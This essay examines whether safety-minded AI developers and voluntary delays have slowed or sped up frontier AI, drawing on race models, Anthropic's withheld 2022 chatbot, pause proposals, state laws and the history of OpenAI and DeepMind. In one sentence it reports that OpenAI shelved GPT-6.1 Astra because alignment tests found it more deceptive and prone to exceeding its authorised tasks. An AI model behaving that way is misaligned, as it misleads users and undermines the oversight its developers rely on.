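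When a follower depends heavily on the leader's work, the leader largely controls the pace of the frontier. In Gan's model, a leader that slows down is never overtaken as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. If the follower gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader, the leader could run at a fifth of its normal speed indefinitely and stay in front.

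The size of the spillovers therefore matters a lot, and nobody has measured it well. In Gan's main case, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, which implies that 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from the leader. The six- and 12-month figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the 81% is only as reliable as they are. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. It would need less than six because computing power keeps growing, so the follower has more at each stage than the leader had.

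### What rivals have done

Google's response to ChatGPT looks like matching. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not made it widely available when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

Google could bring a product forward that quickly because it already had the model. The merger suggests that it also wanted to speed up its research, but nobody knows how fast Google would have moved if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private. The case is good evidence that rivals hurry their releases, but weaker evidence that they speed up their research.

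In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before it answers. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether developers would need fewer chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had said in December that it was aiming for about then. The big American companies didn't slow down, and in April Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year.

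If R1 had pushed closed developers to go faster, open-weight models should have fallen further behind afterwards. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. This is consistent with R1 having sped up the closed developers, but the gap would also have grown if open-weight developers had run into problems. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, further than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind at its release in 2024.

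Experiments can control what rivals see but are less realistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player who got furthest won a large prize but might then suffer a setback. Falling behind drove players to choose the unsafe move, which is some evidence that those who fall behind push harder instead of giving up. However, the unsafe move also earned more in every round, so players had a reason to choose it even without a race.

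#### How far apart developers are

In the simple six-month stop, the delay can't exceed R's lag, so the gaps between real developers matter. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February 2026, scored 156.6 on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed that score 14 days after Gemini's release, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came within half a point of it 56 days after the release. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order could easily be wrong, but the three companies were probably within about two months of one another.

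Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the October lag at six to seven months.

These lags change from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and its lag grew to 93 days by early December because no better open-weight model came out. Raschka also warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader holds its models back for longer than its rivals do, its real lead is longer than its public one.

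There is also indirect evidence of spillovers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the open-weight model that was only six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity. Z.ai may use its computing power unusually well, but it probably also learned from the leaders. It could have done so by reading their papers, hiring their staff or *distilling* their models (training its own model on a stronger model's answers).

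OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each afford their own frontier research, so they probably depend on each other much less than followers depend on them. If one of them stopped and the other two carried on as before, frontier progress would probably be delayed by weeks, or a couple of months at most. If all three stopped, the delay could be much longer, because the followers would lose the developers they learn from.

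### Do developers want to slow down?

Many people who worry about AI think developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would rather go slowly but each goes fast for fear of the others. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, disagreed in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, saying that too many developers don't want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may not care about them.

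Karnofsky accepts that in a real coordination problem, such as littering, people should act as they would want everyone like them to act. He thinks this doesn't apply to AI, because his decision to leave the race would tell us very little about whether others would leave. In the earlier example's terms, he thinks *r*, the chance that one developer's restraint brings about another's, is close to zero. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could more easily hire people who want to be at the frontier.

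Wiblin asked whether other developers would slow down at all. Karnofsky said progress would slow, mainly because fewer people would be working on capabilities. He then considered a stronger case, in which everyone who thinks roughly as he does avoids AI companies and capabilities work. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", and thought it would be bad on balance. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large stake in the answer, as he acknowledged.

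His account of what other developers want looks weaker than it did in 2025. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier development, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, soon said they agreed. If they meant it, the heads of four leading American developers would rather slow down together than race.

But a company gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown that nobody has organised yet. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, and as Gan points out, it has no penalties and doesn't address the pace of AI development. The companies' statements are evidence against Karnofsky, but the accord suggests he may still be right about what they will do.

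Even if developers all wanted to avoid the same catastrophe, they could still race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who would all suffer equally from a catastrophe. In the model, that shared cost cancels out when each player compares moving first with letting a rival move first.

If Karnofsky is right that rivals would move as fast as they could whatever Anthropic did, then Anthropic's presence can't be speeding them up, which counters the charge that safety-minded companies fuel the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues the opposite, that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Google's behaviour after ChatGPT supports a position in between, that a company can want to win from the start and still move faster once a rival has embarrassed it.

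#### Leaving and joining

Suppose a safety-minded developer leads, an equally fast rival is three months behind, and the leader shuts down for good. This sets the frontier back three months, however eager the remaining developers are to race. But if enough of the leader's staff join the rival to make it 10% faster, it makes up the three months in two and a half years, and after that AI is ahead of its original schedule. If instead the rival had been getting most of its ideas from the leader, the slowdown would be large and lasting. Karnofsky's "slight" is a plausible description of the slowdown if one company with strong rivals close behind stops. It is less plausible if everyone who shares his worries stops, since they may be a source of ideas for the developers who remain.

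Suppose a safety-minded company joins as the third developer. It brings in new money and makes rivals compete harder for customers, but it also hires engineers who would otherwise have worked for those rivals. In Gan's model, two racing companies take 27.7 months to get through the period and three take 18, so the newcomer shortens it by almost ten months. That is far more than the two months gained when one of three companies holds back, mainly because of how the model divides the risk. Each company counts an equal share of the total risk as its own doing, and the newcomer's arrival cuts that share from half to a third. If the share doesn't shrink, the newcomer's effect on the pace is much smaller.

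## Attempts to hold AI development back

A developer can delay a release without delaying development. If a company finishes a chatbot and keeps it private for six months, customers wait six months, but the company's researchers can use the chatbot and start on the next one. Later models are delayed only if they depend on the release, for example because investors want to see a product first, or because the release would have frightened rivals into working faster.

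### The chatbot Anthropic kept private

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot called Claude. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME, describes a team in awe of what it had made and a chief executive, Amodei, who was too worried about the consequences to release it. On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had feared starting an arms race and called the decision not to release Claude "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, as NDTV notes.

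An early Claude probably existed. Anthropic published a paper in April 2022 on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant, and it was selling a product within four months of ChatGPT's release. Its motive for waiting is harder to check, because a small company might also have waited for ordinary reasons, such as having too little computing power to serve customers. A commenter under *What just happened?* asked for confirmation from someone with less at stake than Amodei, but none of the replies provided it.

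If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic delayed the first hugely popular chatbot by at most five months, until a rival released one. The effect on later models was probably smaller, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, in August 2022, before the chatbot boom. Keeping Claude private also might not have calmed rivals if they had heard about it anyway.

The delay may have hurt Anthropic for much longer than it lasted. The same commenter thought that if Anthropic had released a chatbot first, Claude might now be the one their grandmother uses, and the company would have more influence with the public and politicians.

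### Keeping ideas quiet

In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a paper on *scaling laws*, showing that a language model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible. He first cited it as an example of how Amodei, who led the work, was unwilling to hold anything back. Commenters on his post gave evidence that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and there was a second-hand report that Amodei had opposed publishing it at all. Ngo retracted the claim, though he was still puzzled that a paper would come out against its team leader's wishes.

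Those six months of secrecy slowed only people outside OpenAI. Its own staff could use the results straight away, and by May 2020 they had published GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Secrecy of this kind extends the leader's lead. It slows progress at the frontier only if outsiders would have used the results to overtake the leader, push it to go faster, or make discoveries it needed.

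Other researchers kept quiet about *chain-of-thought prompting*, getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which makes large models much better at problems such as arithmetic. Ngo says that a researcher known as Janus knew about the method more than a year before it became mainstream and chose not to publicise it widely. A commenter on Ngo's post had pressed EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open models, to do the same. The commenter now writes that it is "unclear" whether this made any difference and that they aren't sure they would do it again.

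The doubt seems reasonable. Google researchers published the method in January 2022 and found that it helped large models far more than small ones, so for much of the period of silence few outsiders had a model it worked well on. But the idea turned out to matter a great deal, as developers have since 2024 trained models to reason at length before they answer. If more people had known about the method in 2021, someone might have tried that sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner.

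People might be able to keep better records of decisions to withhold ideas. One commenter proposed that anyone withholding an idea publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the idea but lets them prove later what they had written. Another had considered this but gave up because showing that an idea was any good would take careful writing and perhaps experiments. A third guessed that having an idea is only a small part of the difficulty of making AI more capable, in which case people who keep quiet are mostly withholding the easy part.

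Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests that journals could verify an AI result and record who found it first, but withhold the details. Leo Szilárd and other physicists used a similar arrangement in the 1940s to stop published nuclear research from helping Germany.

### Delays in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, saying it was far better at hacking than earlier models. The organisations were to use it to secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. So the public got a model of this class roughly five months ahead of that trend,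 even after a two-month wait.

Anthropic's research doesn't appear to have slowed in the meantime, as Claude was taking on a growing share of it. The company wasn't visibly short of money either, and was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026).

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, who runs safety there, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so OpenAI's customers waited a few weeks longer for a new flagship. In the meantime they could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then the top-ranked model.

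OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, which is a narrower claim than saying they slow its research. Fixing GPT-6.1's faults may have taken researchers away from other projects, but it may also have taught them things they needed for GPT-6.2, in which case little time was lost.

One delay in 2026 directly affected development. Kahn reported in August that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack. (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models.) The pause could have delayed the most advanced AI by two weeks at most, and not at all if another company was ahead. Researchers can also plan experiments during a pause, so OpenAI may have made up some of the time.

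More pauses may follow. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until developers agreed on safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. It kept a narrower commitment to delay when it believes it has a significant lead.

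Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

Anthropic's argument is right about the short run, since one developer stopping alone delays AI development little when rivals are close behind. But a promise to pause can affect what rivals expect and promise in return. OpenAI and Google published their own safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Rivals now have less reason to think that Anthropic would stop first.

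The change probably had little immediate effect on pace, because Anthropic never announced a pause under the old policy. The company still says it would like development to be slower. Its *Core views on AI safety* says it "might prefer" a transition lasting centuries, but that it has to prepare for the one it expects. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the company as saying in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and as promising research on how developers could verify that others had stopped. Anthropic's position is now that it would pause if others did too and it could verify that they had.

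### Letters, laws and local votes

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

No leading developer announced a pause. Google merged its research groups in April and said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk announced a new developer, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he criticised the letter and said the company was doing other work on top of GPT-4.

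Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in those six months, but developers spent the time building the models that came out afterwards, and there is no good evidence that the letter delayed any of them. The letter may have had more effect on public debate, and any resulting influence on the pace of development would be slower and harder to trace.

Carl Shulman, an early AI safety researcher whom Ngo quotes, objects to calling for a pause too soon, arguing that a pause would achieve much more later and that an early one, especially if voluntary, may use up the chance to pause when it matters most. To avoid this problem, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) proposes a legislated slowdown that would start as soon as possible and last until developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody would then have to choose the right moment to start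 or stop. The AI Futures Project has similarly proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Laws passed so far do much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will require annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to do so.

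None of these duties limits how large a model a developer may train or how soon it may release one. Compliance also costs too little to matter much to a company with billions in revenue. The laws could slow a release indirectly. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that has promised to pass certain tests before a release would have to wait until it passed them. That requirement also gives developers a reason to promise less. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it.

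A law described as a pause could also fail to slow AI development much. In the discussion under *What just happened?*, Ngo said he could easily imagine politicians passing a "Pause AI" bill that in practice let only the president's favourite developer go ahead, or handed all AI development to the military. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group has always asked for international limits on computing power, enforced through the chip supply chain.

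Local opposition to data centres could also slow AI, although most opponents have other concerns, such as utility bills, water use and air pollution. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry on nearly all of them. A company that one town turns away can often build in another, so a single vote may only delay it while it finds a new site. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still doubling about every nine months in mid-2026, so earlier opposition had not stopped rapid growth. Those figures predate the November votes.

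Grace argued in 2022 that people don't need to understand a technology to slow it down. Badly designed rules and general dislike often delay technologies by accident, whereas speeding up a particular one takes knowledge. If that is right, voters worried about their electricity bills could slow AI more than people worried about AI itself, because there are more of these voters.

### Does pressure slow the careful developers first?

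The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that a campaign against AI companies would do the most harm to those most capable of feeling shame, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, he argued, companies like Facebook, which worried less about the risks, would take the lead. He asked whether people would rather see OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, adding that he had made up the dates.

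In Alexander's example, which uses invented dates, pressure does delay AI by four years. His objection to the pressure is that the wrong company would build AI first. The real gaps between companies are much shorter than four years, so if only one of the three gave in to pressure, the delay would be short too.

Events since then fit part of the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the best-known delays of 2022 and 2026, are both on Alexander's list of companies that care about safety. But the lead hasn't passed to a careless company. When Anthropic kept Claude private, OpenAI took the market. The delays have been too short to test what would happen if all three companies on the list slowed down for a year.

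In reply to Alexander, Grace argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought, while putting enormous effort into alignment problems that looked just as hard. She also disputed the idea that nobody can stop a valuable technology. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, although they never explicitly agreed to hold back.

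These examples show that societies can leave valuable technologies alone for decades. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of those technologies offered a company or an army as large and immediate an advantage over its rivals as AI does.

Grace's other reply is that AI may not be an arms race at all. In one of her games, two players have ten units each, and building AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. The first player's average results are:

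| | The other player doesn't build | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −1 | −6 |
| First player doesn't build | 0 | −10 |

With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those values, each player does best by copying the other, so both can hold back without an enforced agreement.

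The result depends on what both players believe. If both put the danger at 60%, neither needs to build. If one puts it at only 5%, that player will build regardless, and the other should then build too. A single sceptic can therefore restart the race, so a campaign that persuades only the careful developers may achieve very little.

Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would produce "a decent slow-down", though she said she didn't have much evidence. Four heads of leading American developers have since said they want to pace frontier development, but there has been no clear slowdown so far, so either they aren't really convinced or convincing them isn't enough.

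She also questioned how much it matters who wins. In another of her models, a careful developer that puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race, but half of its safety work also protects the winner's AI. With the numbers she chose, the careful developer still does best by going as slowly as possible. This is a good answer to Alexander if the winner uses the safety work, but a reckless winner might not.

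Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, distinguishes two ways a single developer can hold back when it has rivals in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). It can "burn a lead", which means slowing down while it is still ahead, or it can drop out of the race. A developer that burns a lead stays in front but can go slowly only until the lead runs out, whereas one that drops out can stop indefinitely while everyone else carries on.

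Carlsmith is more hopeful about national laws, because a law can slow all the companies in a country together, which keeps the careful ones from falling behind their domestic rivals. But a country that regulates alone may still lose its lead to one that doesn't regulate. If American law had stopped every American developer in early December 2026, and Chinese developers had kept their usual speed, this would have delayed the frontier by about three months, because the best Chinese open-weight model was about that far behind. The delay would have been longer if the Chinese developers had been relying on American models to keep up.

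An international agreement that limited computing power could last longer, but it would gradually weaken as AI methods improved. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or faster if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could do so for decades.

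Checking whether it is safe to resume development could also shorten the pause. Inspectors might need to see a developer's secret methods to judge its next model, and any inspector working for a rival country could pass those methods on. Hidden projects would then improve faster, and the pause would have to end sooner. Such leaks are easier to avoid within one country, because the regulator isn't trying to build the same kind of model.

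## What safety-motivated people did at the leading companies

The charge that safety-motivated people sped up AI rests on a few events between 2010, when DeepMind started, and late 2022, when three companies each had a good chatbot and one of them released it. Most public knowledge of these events comes from three accounts. Ngo wrote *What just happened?* partly from memory. The journalist Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis. Mallaby learned from over 100 AI insiders, according to *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026).

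Both books come close to making this charge. Mallaby concludes that competition has overridden people's commitments to safety, according to RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026). Hao argues that OpenAI justified ever larger models by treating AGI as inevitable. Ngo finds it notable that two outsiders both saw safety arguments backfiring, but he says each is only partly right and that Hao often seems to be trying to make the tech industry look bad. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has also called Hao unreliable about that company.

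### DeepMind

Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had been warning about superintelligence for years, introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who made the first large investment in the company. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety work, later bought about 1% of DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014.

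Legg was plainly safety-motivated, but Hassabis is harder to classify. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Mallaby portrays him as a pure scientist who wants to surpass Newton and Einstein, but also as someone who identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel who decides the outcome of a war with aliens. Hassabis has warned about the dangers of AI, but he might well have tried to build it even if he hadn't worried about them.

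Few investors in 2010 would have backed a company that wanted to build AGI and had no product. Without Yudkowsky's introduction, the founders might have needed another year or two to find the money, or might have given up. If they had given up, their researchers would probably have worked at universities, Google Brain (started in 2011), or Facebook's AI lab (opened in 2013).

Delaying DeepMind wouldn't have delayed chatbots by the same amount. The company became famous for systems that learned to play Atari games and Go, while today's language models come mostly from work done elsewhere. DeepMind's effect on other people may have mattered more. It showed investors that an AGI company could succeed, and its sale to Google worried the people who went on to found OpenAI.

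Safety-motivated people at DeepMind also did capabilities work that seems to have led nowhere. Ngo recalls that by 2018 Hassabis held nearly all the executive power, but Legg had recently set up two teams, one of which worked on safety. The other, which some of Ngo's friends there nicknamed the "danger team", tried to build AGI by training AIs to control characters in simulated worlds. For a while it was developing a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which agents would hunt and eat one another as animals did during evolution. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

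Most of DeepMind's staff didn't share Legg's concerns. A commenter under *What just happened?* who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company told researchers to answer questions about existential risk by saying that such alarmism came from science fiction, and then to steer the conversation towards health or climate. It took months of internal lobbying to change this.

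### The founding of OpenAI

Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Musk feared that Google would control AGI. Earlier that year, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, gave OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board.

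The founders described OpenAI as partly a safety project, but Ngo thinks Altman was lying about his motives. Ngo remembers Altman arguing that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer, because it would leave less unused computing power for a later, sudden jump. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power. The two positions conflict, but Altman could have changed his mind or held both without thinking hard about either.

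Without OpenAI, most of its researchers would have carried on elsewhere. Sutskever came from Google, and others came from universities. For its first few years OpenAI worked largely on robots and video games, as DeepMind did, and it is hard to find a later advance whose date this work changed by much. OpenAI's founding mattered for the pace of AI because the company later bet a great deal of money and computing power on language models, and a replacement would have needed to make the same bet to have the same effect.

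### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

The first GPT model, from June 2018, was mainly the work of Sutskever and his colleague Alec Radford. It used the *transformer*, a neural network design that Google researchers had published a year earlier and that lets developers spread training over many chips. The model had 117 million parameters and attracted little notice.

Amodei ran safety research at OpenAI, where his staff had been trying human feedback on toy problems such as teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. He wanted to try it on something richer, and told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". According to Hao, Radford collected a better dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models. The largest was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Geoffrey Irving, one of the safety researchers,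 told Mallaby that they had struggled to make models obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

The work also helped OpenAI raise money. Microsoft was considering investing $1 billion in the company, but Bill Gates, who still advised Microsoft, was unimpressed by OpenAI's robots and games. Hao reports that in April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed Gates an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer some questions, and that this softened his objections enough for the deal to go through.

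Microsoft then built OpenAI a computer with ten thousand of the best chips available, when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand on one model, although some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Hao says he argued for scaling as fast as possible but delaying the model's release, so that OpenAI could use its lead to work on safety. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. The resulting model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and offered outside companies access within weeks.

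Amodei had support for this from others at OpenAI. By Hao's account, Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible, and Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted to raise the company's profile. If the safety researchers had refused to help, OpenAI might still have built a model like GPT-3, but probably later and in smaller steps.

Two claims about who pushed for scale need correcting. Mallaby writes that the scaling "favored by Amodei, Irving, and Christiano" turned out to be the starting gun for the AI race, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent RLHF, told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo made the second claim, about Amodei and the scaling-laws paper, and has retracted it.

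#### Who else would have scaled up?

Google, Facebook and university groups were all improving language models before GPT-2, and none of this was safety work. In early 2018 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published ELMo, which learned from ordinary text and could then help with many language tasks. In October 2018 Google published BERT, a transformer with 340 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the first GPT.

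Other companies' models then grew quickly. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. Microsoft's model was fifty times the size of BERT, which had come out 16 months earlier. If that growth had continued, another company would have reached the size of GPT-3 in late 2020, about six months after OpenAI did. Six months is probably too short an estimate, because GPT-2 had encouraged the other companies, and Nvidia's model used the same design. The next tenfold increase would also have cost far more than the last, so somebody would have had to approve a much larger budget.

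Hao doubts that anyone would have. She argues that the global race to build ever larger models could only have started at OpenAI, because of its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Google had invented the transformer, and after GPT-3 Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model. Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Facebook's leaders turned down researchers who asked for similar resources. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion without explaining clearly what it would build and what that would be good for.

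This is good evidence that executives elsewhere were reluctant, but "only" is too strong. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 6,144 of Google's own chips. Google was willing to train a model three times the size of GPT-3 before it had seen a chatbot succeed. It had seen GPT-3, though, so we can't infer from PaLM when Google would have done this unprompted.

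Ngo thinks Hao is wrong because she doesn't take Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, seriously enough. As chips improve, a project that only OpenAI would pay for becomes one that a cautious company, and eventually a university, can afford. That makes a long delay unlikely. For a model like GPT-3, a delay of one to three years seems more plausible than either six months or a decade.

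### Irving's move to DeepMind

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019. DeepMind's senior scientists paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2, which they saw as feats of engineering. Hassabis thought language had limited value to a machine with no experience of the real world. Earlier in 2019, Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had told its safety team that AGI might be about six years away because scaling would work. Ngo recalls that almost nobody at the company except Legg agreed.

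Irving brought to DeepMind a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", which argued that text already contains what people have learned from living in the world. Mallaby says Irving also knew, but couldn't tell his new colleagues, that OpenAI had models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which had 280 billion parameters. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback.

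Irving is the clearest example of one safety-motivated person changing what a rival company did. But Hao says GPT-3 also led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and OpenAI published GPT-3 only seven months after Irving arrived. If he hadn't joined, DeepMind would probably have started no more than a year later, though it might have taken longer to catch up without someone who had done the work before.

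Some people at DeepMind defended the change by arguing that training a system on human writing was a safer route to AGI than the company's usual method, *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Ngo replies that anyone so afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, which applies reinforcement learning to language models. He takes their willingness to do so as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. They may only have been inconsistent, and the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team still thinks language models are safer than the likely alternatives.

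### Three chatbots in 2022

By 2021 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers him describing it as alignment work, with roughly the argument that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several alignment researchers joined the project. Another commenter, who worked at OpenAI at the time, says he told everyone involved that this was obviously a bad argument.

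WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". OpenAI kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and training on human feedback but dropped the browsing, which was unreliable. ChatGPT also used methods from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that followed instructions. People disagree about whether human feedback was essential to ChatGPT's success.

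When OpenAI released ChatGPT, two other companies had a similar system that they hadn't released:

| Chatbot | Developer | Safety-motivated people involved | Position in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Schulman, and the alignment researchers on WebGPT and InstructGPT | Released to the public |
| Claude | Anthropic | The company's founders and many of its staff | Trained by the summer, kept private |
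| Sparrow | DeepMind | Irving, who led the work | Described in a September paper, kept private |

Claude and Sparrow are Ngo's evidence that the "someone else" who might have gone first was largely other safety-minded researchers.

Other companies were also letting people use their language models. Meta, Facebook's parent company, released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. In September two former Google researchers opened Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters. In mid-November Meta released Galactica, a model for scientists, and withdrew the public demo after three days because it made up facts. Google had been letting small numbers of people try its LaMDA model.

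If OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all held back, the public would still have had chatbots in 2022, but worse ones. None of the other developers' products attracted nearly as much investment as ChatGPT did. A good general-purpose assistant from one of those developers might have taken another six months to two years. Character.AI's founders had left Google partly because it wouldn't release their chatbot, which suggests that people who wanted to sell one could find a way even when a large company was cautious.

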